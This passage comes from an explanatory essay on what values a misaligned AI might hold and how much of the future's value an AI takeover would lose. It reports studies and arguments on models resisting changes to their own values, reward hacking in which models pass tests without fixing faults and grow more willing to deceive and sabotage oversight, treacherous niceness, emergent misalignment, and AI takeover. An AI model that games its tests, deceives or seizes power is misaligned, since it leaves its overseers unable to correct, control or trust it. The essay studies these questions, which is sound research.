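He also describes how this could fail. Internet text is running out, so future systems may get most of their later training from automated tasks like games and software engineering. That would reward traits that make an AI productive, such as keeping code well organised or disliking it when a task runs late. An AI with these drives might use large parts of the universe for something worthless to humans. Davidson still expects it to create a lot of value, because developers would also train it to be helpful, harmless and honest. The amount of this second kind of training may vary by industry, and a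 counselling AI may get far more of it than a logistics AI.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that learns the way brains do, is much more pessimistic. In his essay *Foom & Doom 2*, he says he thinks today's language models get their abilities mostly by doing what humans would do in similar circumstances. As a rough illustration, he supposes that an untrained model would produce a certain difficult proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, human feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30%. Counted in factors of ten, pretraining accounts for about 95% of the increase. Byrnes therefore agrees that current models are probably not acting nice to hide scheming, since they learned niceness from people who are usually sincere about it.

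An AI can also succeed by having a goal and searching for actions that achieve it. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that only this method could take an AI far beyond what humans already know, and that it produces ruthlessness by default. In his examples, "it's good if the human is happy" becomes a drive to make the human's happiness as likely as possible, perhaps by drugging them, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

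To defend this, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and asks whether they could invent new sciences, as humanity has. He thinks they would have to select new ideas by their results, because errors would build up if they kept whatever seemed right. The influence of human text would fade over the centuries.

A commenter replied that social instincts keep humans from becoming ruthless when they learn this way, and that an AI that imitates humans might retain something similar. The commenter also pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, which weakens the claim that models get their abilities mainly from imitation. That trend is a cause for alarm, though, if Byrnes's reasoning is right.

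Neither side expects an AI that pursues paperclips. Byrnes's ruthless AI gets its desires from a reward that programmers wrote, so it would pursue a distorted version of something they wanted. For example, one program he mentions paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. A superintelligence with a distorted goal might fill the universe with drugged humans. That might be worth no more than a universe of paperclips, and could be worse, but the programmers would have had some chance of predicting it from the reward.

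### Knowing values and having them

Barnett accepts that an AI could learn human concepts without acquiring human preferences. Byrnes explains the difference with the example of a man called Ahmed, who stands in a queue and gets ice cream. Someone watching learns how to get ice cream and something about what Ahmed wants, but has no reason to join the queue unless they already like ice cream. Understanding other people's feelings does not necessarily make anyone kinder, since soldiers use the same understanding against their enemies. Most people overlook the distinction because their social instincts make them feel sorry for Ahmed automatically if he looks sad.

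Pretraining partly removes the distinction between what a model observes and what it does. When a language model is trained on a text in which the next letter is "a", it becomes more likely to write "a" in that context. Humans imitate more selectively. They might take up skateboarding because someone they admire does it, but not because someone they despise does. A model trained on a million kind messages will tend to write kind messages, whether or not kindness is one of its goals. It has also been trained on threats and swindles, so it can write those too.

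Later training favours some of these tendencies over others, based only on what the model does. Byrnes sorts a pretrained model's behaviour into niceness that would last, niceness that would turn to betrayal at the first good opportunity, and behaviour that is grumpy or incoherent. In his account, human feedback removes most of the grumpy and incoherent behaviour but cannot separate lasting niceness from the treacherous kind, because they look the same. Rewarding success by any available means then favours treachery. Byrnes is guessing at the proportions of each kind of behaviour, and he calls his diagram of them oversimplified.

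Training can correct bad values that show in an AI's behaviour, because developers can penalise bad behaviour just as they penalise false predictions. This fails if the AI is only pretending to have the goal its makers want, the exception that Grace allowed. To show that a model has a value, researchers need evidence that the value guides its choices in situations unlike those in its training.

### What models choose when asked

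The best-known attempt to measure models' values is *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote descriptions of 500 possible states of the world, ranging from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models pairs of these descriptions and asked which state each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

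They then checked whether a utility function could account for the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome *x* varies randomly around an average μₓ with variance σₓ², and the probability that the language model picks *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the language model should pick *x* about 84% of the time.

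This worked better for more capable models. The largest ones preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in fewer than 1% of the triples tested. When researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their own values, as Omohundro would have expected.

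Some of the preferences were ugly. Answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, the model might deny favouring one country's people over another's. On the other hand, larger models tended to dislike outcomes in which an AI gained power by force, with some exceptions.

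These look like human faults, since people also rank nationalities and put themselves first. An AI that valued lives the way GPT-4o's answers suggest would be unjust, but unlike a paperclip maximiser, it would still want people to live. Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar preferences, probably because the models learned from much of the same text. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that an AI's goal is a random draw from an immense space of possible goals. However, the researchers chose the outcomes to test, so they could not detect a desire for anything they had not included, such as a particular molecular shape.

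Later studies have raised doubts about whether these answers reveal values at all. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the same list and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each, making 100 "ladders" of seven steps from least to most desirable. They had models choose between every step and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. If a model prefers some medical advance to a new park, it should not switch to the park when the advance becomes more impressive. A ladder passes against a given alternative only if the model picks each step at least as often as any lower step.

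| Version of GPT-5.4 | Passes without reasoning | Passes with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Consistency increased when the models had time to reason, but contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues had found, it did not simply increase with size. The test is strict by design, because a model fails the whole ladder if there is a dip at any step. A model with an independent 91% chance of getting each of the six upward steps right would pass only about 57% of the time. So the scores are compatible with preferences that mostly point in the right direction, but not with a precise and stable utility function.

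Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for what they say they prefer. They repeated the forced choices with seven models and found consistent rankings, which predicted about 94% of new choices. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and grant abstracts, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won a competition. Other language models judged the entries without seeing what was at stake.

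| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Highly preferred outcome against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Plea to try hard against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models could write better when urged to, and they wrote worse when success would fund something harmful. But offering them an outcome they ranked highly made no reliable difference to how well they wrote. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's consistent choices are not evidence that it has preferences that motivate it in other situations.

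The experiment may be weaker evidence against models having values than it seems. In three of its four subject areas, both outcomes saved some number of lives, either of people of different religions or nationalities or of different animals. A decent person might rank these outcomes and still do their best work for each. The poorer work for harmful causes suggests that consequences can matter to a model when the moral difference is large.

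The results also depend on how researchers ask the questions. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that survey-style measures of models' cultural values change a great deal with question format. A forced choice can even create a preference where there was none, which is why *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds the options "equal preference" and "depends". The models in these studies show nothing like the single-mindedness of a paperclip maximiser. If it answered honestly, a paperclip maximiser would prefer more paperclips to fewer in every format, and it would write a better essay if the prize was a paperclip factory.

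### Narrow training and broad malice

Some experiments deliberately make models misbehave. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The effect depends on what the code seems to be for. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that it largely disappeared when the same vulnerable code was presented as material for a security course.

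Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it. They trained versions of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of either insecure code or bad advice in one of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They then asked each model 44 unrelated questions and counted the answers that showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A model trained only on bad advice about cars suggested that someone who needed cash quickly rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money. Models trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

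Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for wrong answers in a narrow field. The model became broadly misaligned, and in its reasoning it sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy" persona. A reward is a number and carries far less information than written examples, so Wang and colleagues suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it.

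They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many simpler features. Among 2.1 million features, they found ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm.

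Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model many characters, some of them bad. A villain is likely to write insecure code, so training a model on such code makes it act more like a villain on other questions too. This also helps explain why the misalignment was easy to undo. Training on a few hundred good examples was enough to suppress it, even when the examples came from a different field.

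Later work supports this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces misalignment from four unrelated fields in one open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to a shared set of internal directions that existed before the harmful training. Blocking those directions during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the model without harmful training produced up to 45.4%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the ones most closely connected to such features in four models, and kept finding stories about villains, domination and agents that do harm.

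The misbehaving models looked human-like and malicious, unlike squiggle maximisers. They acted like villains because they learned from human writing, which includes villains. If a superintelligence went wrong in this way, the future it created might contain deliberate cruelty, which would be worse than a future filled with paperclips.

It would also matter which bad character it had learned. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also reports that misalignment was uneven across questions, and that a model's internal activity before the harmful training helped predict where misalignment would appear, so the outcome was not arbitrary.

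However, the method exaggerates the resemblance to villains. Wang and colleagues discarded incoherent answers and sampled again, and they counted a wish for more power as misaligned only if it was malicious or illegal. A strange but harmless-sounding desire would not have raised the misalignment score. They also chose training data that a bad person might have written. An AI that became misaligned while learning to run a factory efficiently would have been trained on different data.

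### Why cheating does not reveal a final goal

Reward hacking is closer to what might happen in ordinary training. A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score without doing what its makers wanted, for instance by making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault. Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on real coding problems. These models became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but scored zero on the main test of broad misalignment. Even so, the toxic persona feature became more active in one of them after it learned to cheat.

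Models with very different final goals could cheat on the same coding test, so cheating does not show that a model's main goal is to get high scores. The table gives some hypothetical examples.

| What the model is after | Why it cheats | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A high score | Cheating raises the score | A test that detects cheating |
| Completing the task as it understands it | It takes passing the tests to be the task | Clearer instructions |
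| A satisfied user | A finished program looks good | A user who prefers an honest failure |
| Paperclips | Good results get it released into the world | A risk that cheating would prevent its release |
| Nothing in particular | Training reinforced the habit | Training that reinforces another habit |

A model's cheating rate does not distinguish between these explanations. A low rate does not prove that a model has good goals either, because a paperclip maximiser that expected its makers to catch it would also avoid cheating. To learn more, researchers would have to change the conditions and see which models stopped cheating. Even then, they could not easily distinguish a model whose goal is a high score from one that pursues the score as a means to something else.

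Reward hacking is still the most plausible route from present training to something like paperclips. Suppose that years of automated tasks taught an AI to value passed tests for their own sake, and that it then became powerful enough to pass as many as it liked. It might fill the universe with trivial programs and trivial tests for them to pass. Few people would see any value in the result, and no one would have predicted it, as in Yudkowsky's revised version of the paperclip story. Davidson has a similar worry about an AI that hates to see the clock run down.

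### A wrong goal or no stable goal

Models may also fail because they are not consistently pursuing anything. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two possibilities with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error. A delivery robot that always stops 10 metres east of the right door has a mean squared error of 100, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A robot that stops 10 metres east half the time and 10 metres west the other half has the same mean squared error. Its average position is right, however, so its error is all variance and its incoherence is 1.

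Each model attempted the same questions and tasks many times, usually at least 30. The models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks covered science questions, general knowledge, repairing real software, and multiple-choice questions about safety. In every case, the longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Even on a single question, a model's longer attempts were less consistent than its shorter ones. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time to a question about being disconnected.

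Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but, if anything, less coherent on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

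The failures in this study look sloppy rather than alien or malicious. Hägele and colleagues expect that advanced AI will sometimes cause the equivalent of industrial accidents, but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, the paperclip maximiser is misleading as much because it pursues one goal consistently as because that goal is making paperclips.

There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. Incoherence is variance's share of the error, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 60 to 2 and variance from 40 to 8, incoherence doubles from 40% to 80%. The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the rewards for them were not seriously wrong. Where the reward is wrong, they worry that bias would dominate as models improve. They see their results as a reason to do more research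 on reward hacking.

Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to the same question reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. The paper notes that an AI acting in the world often cannot undo a step and try again. But it could still compare many plans before acting on one.

An AI that could not stick to a plan would also struggle to take over the world, so incoherence lowers the chance of a takeover more than it changes what would happen afterward. A system capable of seizing power and holding it for billions of years would presumably be coherent, so its goal would matter.

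### From present models to a superintelligence

None of these models is a superintelligence, and none has had the chance to choose among all possible arrangements of matter. Mazeika and colleagues learned how models rank 500 situations that people can easily imagine. If extremal Goodhart applies, a model could rank familiar outcomes much as a person would and still prefer some unimaginable pattern to all of them. So the studies are good evidence that models' everyday preferences aren't arbitrary, but much weaker evidence about what models would do if they controlled all the matter in a galaxy.

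The character a model shows may also not control its goals. If Marks and colleagues are right that training brings out one of the many characters a model has learned to simulate, the model may have no goals beyond that character's, which would be human-like. But a system could also play a character as an actor does, for its own reasons. Experiments that switch misalignment on and off by changing a persona's internal representation suggest that the character helps control how present models behave, but they do not show that it still would after far more reinforcement learning.

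Researchers also cannot rely on a model's description of itself. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained the open model Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful example, such as risky financial advice. Some of the resulting models behaved badly and described themselves as misaligned. Others behaved badly but identified themselves as aligned AI systems. The latter may have been deliberately deceptive, or they might have learned harmful habits without updating their account of themselves.

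Current models have also not reflected on their values at length. Ajayi and colleagues found that even a little reasoning made preferences more consistent. But an AI could resolve conflicts among its values in many ways, and nobody knows which it would choose. Davidson notes that people a thousand years ago might have said that only God was good, a view that did not survive later discoveries, although they also loved friendship, stories and food. An AI that learned far more than humans know might revise its values just as drastically and end up with goals that look alien, even if it began with human ones. Davidson thinks people give this possibility too much weight, because human values could change just as much if humans stayed in control.

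## Researchers' numerical estimates of what would be lost

Experiments on present models don't show how much of the future's value a misaligned superintelligence would destroy, but several researchers have guessed. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said he often thinks about existential risk as the expected fraction of its potential that humanity loses, without a sharp line between complete and partial disasters. Let *p* be the chance of an AI takeover. Let *m* be the average value of the future under an AI that takes over, as a share of what people would otherwise have achieved. The expected loss from takeover is then

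*p* × (1 − *m*).

Arguments about AI risk are mostly about *p*, but *m* can matter just as much. If *p* is 20%, the expected loss is 20% when *m* is 0, 15% when *m* is 0.25, and only 2% when *m* is 0.9.

### What each estimate measures

Those three values of *m* come from Christiano, who guessed in 2018 that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover 25% of the value that people lose by failing to align it. He added that more thought could move the figure down to 0% or above 90%. Because he was discussing good successors as a backup plan, it is unclear whether the 25% describes the misaligned AIs that companies would build by default or carefully chosen ones.

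In 2024, Greenblatt compared other futures with one under his own control, leaving aside trade with other civilisations. He guessed that putting humanity in charge instead would lose about a third of the value, since many people's values on reflection are probably close to his. For AI control, his figure was more like a ninth. He had very little confidence in either number.

His wording is ambiguous. He expected to like AI values less than human ones, so the ninth must be what remains under AI control, not what is lost. On the literal reading, human control keeps 2/3 of the value and AI control keeps 1/9. But he may have meant that human control keeps only 1/3, so that each step away from his own values divides the value by three. The literal reading fits better with another of his guesses, that if humans keep control, more than half of all distant computing power will go to whatever people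 favour after careful, altruistic reflection.

Barnett gave a ranking during an online argument about how bad it would be to cede the universe to AIs.

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Aligned AI, built tomorrow | 100% |
| Aligned AI, built in 100 years | 50% |
| Unaligned AI, built in 100 years | 25% |
| Unaligned AI, built tomorrow | 15% |

These numbers reflect how much Barnett cares about people now alive, their relationships and their present values. Much of that will be gone in a century whatever happens, so delay halves the value of an aligned AI. This is presumably also why he would prefer an unaligned AI to arrive late, after today's people have lived out their lives. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he argues that alignment may be roughly neutral for a total utilitarian. That would raise his estimate of *m* from 15% to nearly 100%, even if his predictions about AI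 stayed the same.

In a 2022 essay written with Rob Bensinger's help, Soares sorted futures into seven categories and gave probabilities for them instead of an average. A strong utopia achieves at least 95% of the future's potential value. A weak utopia achieves less than that, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilisations. A "pretty good" future is at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022. Futures in the two "meh" categories are worse than that but no worse than an empty universe. The table shows his odds, converted to percentages, for a humanity that never builds advanced AI.

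| Kind of future | If nobody interferes | Allowing for aliens |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | 14% | 3% |
| Weak utopia | 68% | 15% |
| Pretty good | 3% | 21% |
| Meh, with much conscious experience | 7% | 15% |
| Meh, with little or none | 7% | 42% |
| Weak dystopia (worse than empty) | 1% | 3% |
| Strong dystopia (about as bad as possible) | About 0% | About 0% |

In the right-hand column, humans have only a 20% chance of keeping control. Evolved aliens have a 50% chance of taking over, and a misaligned AI that aliens built has a 30% chance.

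Soares considers a strong utopia practically certain if humans solve every problem of aiming a superintelligence at what they would ideally want. *Solving alignment isn't enough for a flourishing future* replies that this may hold only for very strong definitions of alignment. If humans build a misaligned superintelligence, Soares expects a wasteland of molecular squiggles by default, which falls in the unconscious "meh" category. He was about 90% confident that, of hundreds of unrelated superintelligences produced at random, fewer than 1% would be conscious.

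To turn Soares's forecasts into a value for *m*, we would need to know how much each kind of future is worth. He has a vague intuition that value drops by a big factor at each step down this list: humanity's ideal future, one that humans run without superintelligence, one under a random alien species, and one under a random misaligned AI. If each step divided the value by ten, for example, the misaligned AI's future would be worth 0.001 times as much as the ideal one.

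The next table sets the estimates side by side.

| Who | What counts as 1 | Human control | Misaligned AI in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | The value lost by failing to align AI | Not estimated | 0.25, but perhaps 0 or over 0.9 |
| Greenblatt | Greenblatt's own control | 2/3, or perhaps 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Barnett | Aligned AI built tomorrow | 1 if AI is aligned | 0.15 |
| Soares | The future's full potential | Near 1 with an ideally aligned AI | Near 0 |
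| MacAskill | The best feasible future | 0.1, as an illustration | Roughly 0 |

The estimates also differ in which future they count as zero. Greenblatt thinks a misaligned AI's future would be considerably better than one in which nobody ever made much use of other galaxies, but probably somewhat worse than one in which Earth produced no spacefaring civilisation, because aliens might then have used those galaxies. If the second future counted as zero instead of the first, his estimate of a ninth would become negative. Wei Dai put the expected value below even that of an empty universe.

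### What an average can hide

An average of 1/9 is compatible with very different views about which goals matter. Perhaps every misaligned AI would leave a future worth about 1/9. Or perhaps a third of them would leave one worth 1/3 and the rest would leave nothing:

(1/3 × 1/3) + (2/3 × 0) = 1/9.

In the second case, the gap between a good misaligned AI and a bad one is 1/3. If human control is also worth 1/3, and AI control is worth 1/9 on average, the gap between them is only 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9. Which misaligned AI took over would then matter more than whether one took over.

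If human control is worth 2/3, as Greenblatt's words literally imply, the average gap between human and AI control is 5/9, and keeping control matters more than which AI takes over. But the value could also be concentrated in fewer AIs. If one misaligned AI in six would do as well as humanity, at 2/3, and the other five would leave nothing, AI control is still worth 1/9 on average. The gap between good and bad AIs is then 2/3, again larger than the 5/9 gap between human and AI control.

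More generally, suppose a fraction *f* of misaligned AIs are equally good, the rest are worthless, and human control is worth *h*. To keep the average at 1/9, each good AI must be worth 1/(9*f*). The choice of AI matters more than human control when

1/(9*f*) > *h* − 1/9.

This holds if *f* is below 1/2 when *h* is 1/3, or below 1/5 when *h* is 2/3. Greenblatt did not say how he thought value was spread among misaligned AIs, so his estimate doesn't settle the matter. But it conflicts with the indifference claim, because an average of 1/9 would mean that either misaligned AIs typically leave a good deal of value or some leave far more than others.

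### An AI that seizes power is not a typical AI

Greenblatt's estimate is about AIs that have taken power, and he noted that this affects what values to expect them to have. Davidson develops the same point in the 2025 note for Forethought, which compares an AI takeover with a takeover by one person or a small group using AI.

Davidson expects future AIs to live up to human moral standards better, on average, than a randomly chosen person. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still gain from behaving badly when nobody is watching. Developers can choose what to reward in an AI and can monitor its actions, and even its thinking, far more closely than a society can monitor its members. But most people, and perhaps most AIs, would not seize the world, so the comparison has to be between the people and AIs that would.

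This can reverse the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine out of ten possible AIs score 8 out of 10 for the quality of their values and the tenth scores 0. Nine out of ten people score 6 and the tenth scores 2. The AIs average 7.2 and the people 5.6. But if only those who score below 3 would seize power, an AI that seizes power scores 0 and a person who does so scores 2. Davidson thinks something like this could happen because people know much less about what future AIs will value than about what humans value, so the worst AIs could be much worse than the worst people.

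He then points out a flaw in this picture. Whether an agent seizes power depends less on how good its long-term goals are than on whether it respects laws, property and other people's freedom. An agent that cares only about results has a reason to take over even if the results it wants are excellent. A takeover therefore shows mainly that developers failed to make the AI accept correction from people, though they may still have succeeded in giving it good values.

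This offers more hope if failures of obedience and failures of good values have separate causes. Imagine 100 possible AIs, of which 80 are obedient and 80 have good values. If the failures are unrelated, 16 of the 20 disobedient AIs have good values. If the same mistakes cause both, none of the 20 do. Davidson thinks a takeover would probably mean that training in good values had also gone less well than hoped, but that obedience may have difficulties of its own. He calls the takeover strong evidence against obedience and only moderate evidence of worse values.

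Davidson expects anyone who seized the world to be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless, although a ruler with secure power and plenty of everything would have less reason to mistreat others. He also thinks an AI able to take over would avoid some disastrous mistakes, for instance in handling threats, that a human ruler might make without AI advice. Overall, he leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover, though he describes his note as rough. Because the note compares AI takeover only with takeover by a human, it doesn't imply that AI takeover would be better than continued democracy, and its conclusion can't be checked against Greenblatt's figure, which is for human control in general.

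### Replies to Davidson

In a LessWrong discussion of the Forethought note, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, said its reasoning was right if alignment is easy but not if it is hard. He expected developers to rely more on reinforcement learning that rewards results, which he thought would probably make alignment much harder. When Davidson asked whether this affected only the chance of a takeover or also how bad one would be, Hubinger said it affected both.

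This matters because most takeovers would happen if alignment is hard. Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that the chance of a takeover is 5% if it is easy and 50% if it is hard. Suppose also that an AI that takes over leaves a future worth 0.3 in the easy case and 0.01 in the hard one. A simple average of the two gives 0.155. But ten out of every eleven takeovers occur in the hard case, so the average over actual takeovers is

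(1/11 × 0.3) + (10/11 × 0.01) ≈ 0.036.

These numbers are all invented, but they show how someone can be optimistic about AI in general and still give *m* a low value.

Another reader challenged Davidson's expectation that AIs would want things people could recognise, pointing out that neural networks trained by reinforcement learning often acquire goals their trainers did not intend. One network, for example, learned to identify rulers instead of tumours. Someone replied that this shows AIs may not want what people tell them to want, but not that they would want something human concepts cannot describe, since "find rulers" is a clear goal. The reader accepted the criticism but still expected stranger goals in more complex systems, while admitting to having no strong evidence.

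The same reader thought an AI would be much more likely than a human ruler to cause extinction, because hardly any competent person wants everyone dead, and most of what people want involves other people. A critic replied that every past ruler has needed followers, but one with advanced AI could replace them with machines that were funnier, friendlier and harder working. The first reader answered that survivors under even a terrible ruler might one day bring about something better, which extinction rules out.

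One commenter was fairly hopeful about distant galaxies under a human dictator, because even cruel people seldom care strongly about what happens there. A dictator might spoil the regions nearby and leave most of the universe pretty good. Someone else objected that a person who craved power would have no reason to let anyone use those galaxies. Such a ruler might convert all the matter in reach into stored energy to live as long as physics allows, which would leave the universe about as empty of value as one full of paperclips.

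### Preventing takeovers or making them less bad

If misaligned AIs differ in value, people could aim either to make a takeover less likely or to make the AI that takes over a better one. With human control worth *h*, the expected value of the future is

(1 − *p*)*h* + *pm*.

Take *p* as 20% and *m* as 1/9. Raising *m* by 0.02 adds 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004. Lowering *p* by an amount *d* adds *d*(*h* − *m*). If *h* is 1/3, the two are equal when

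*d* = 0.004 / (2/9) = 0.018.

So a small improvement in the average misaligned AI would be worth as much as cutting the chance of takeover by 1.8 percentage points, from 20% to 18.2%. If *h* is 2/3, it would be worth a cut of only about 0.7 points.

The improvement is worth more to people who think a takeover is more likely. At a takeover probability of 80%, the same rise in *m* is worth as much as cutting that probability by 7.2 percentage points if *h* is 1/3, or by 2.9 points if *h* is 2/3. Someone who thinks a takeover is nearly certain therefore has the strongest reason to ask whether anything could make it less bad. They can ignore the question only if they think *m* is fixed, for instance because nobody can influence which goals a misaligned AI will have.

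According to one reply to Davidson, extra alignment work makes a difference mainly where people would otherwise have narrowly failed, and an AI that they had almost aligned is more likely to have kept some human values. If such AIs were worth 0.2 instead of 1/9, preventing their takeovers would gain less. With *h* at 1/3, the equivalent cut in *p* would rise from 1.8 points to 3. But if narrow failures tended to be near misses that create suffering, preventing them would gain more.

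One change to training can also serve both aims. Davidson suggests that developers could train a software-writing AI in a virtual company with colleagues and customers, instead of on solitary tasks with automatic scores. They would sometimes check how the AI had treated its colleagues and customers, as well as whether its program worked. Davidson thinks this would make the AI less likely to attempt a takeover, and more likely to create a good future if it succeeded. Nobody has measured how much such training would change *p* or *m*.

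### How much the numbers can tell anyone

None of the estimates comes from data or a detailed model. Christiano said his was only what he would answer if forced to guess. Barnett had not thought much about the exact figures. Soares called his estimates unstable and off the cuff, and expected some to be inconsistent.

The people making these guesses may not be answering the same question. One reader of Soares's essay began filling in probabilities but gave up, unsure whose values were supposed to define a good future, and was told to use their own. Another participant would count an AI that happened to do exactly what its makers wanted, without any effort on their part, as aligned by accident rather than misaligned. Classifying AIs this way removes the best accidental outcomes from the misaligned group and so lowers that group's average.

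Even in a formal model, the answer depends heavily on an assumption about what is worth having. Barnett cites work by the economist Chad Jones on how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for the growth that AI might bring. If each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, a gamble with a one-in-three chance of extinction can be worth taking. If extra consumption loses its value faster than that, the acceptable risk is very low, unless AI also greatly extends people's lives.

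People who compare even rough numbers can find that they disagree less than they thought. Barnett's opponent in the online argument believed Barnett saw little loss in an AI takeover, while Barnett thought his opponent saw almost no value in unaligned AI. The opponent, who had put the value of a future under unaligned AI at 10–30%, began to suspect that they had only minor quantitative disagreements and asked Barnett for a number. Barnett replied with the ranking, which gives 15% for an unaligned AI built tomorrow.

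Numbers also commit people to things they may not have noticed. On Barnett's ranking, a century's delay that guaranteed alignment would lead to a future worth 0.5. If the chance of aligning an AI built tomorrow is *a*, building it is worth

*a* + 0.15(1 − *a*) = 0.15 + 0.85*a*,

which exceeds 0.5 when *a* is above about 41%. Barnett generally opposes pausing AI. To reject even this ideal delay, he would have to think the chance of success now was at least that high. (A shorter pause would cost less on his scale, and a real one would not guarantee anything.)

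Someone who dismisses the differences between misaligned AIs because all their futures are worth tiny fractions of the ideal would, by the same standard, have to dismiss the difference between those futures and an ordinary human one. In a discussion of *P(utopia) is more important than P(doom)*, one participant called a superintelligence aligned to normal human values a big win. The essay's author replied that this outcome hardly affects the expected value, because utopia is worth so much more. If utopia is worth 1, a normal human future might be worth 0.001 and a misaligned AI's future 0.0002. Both round to zero, but the human future is five times as good.
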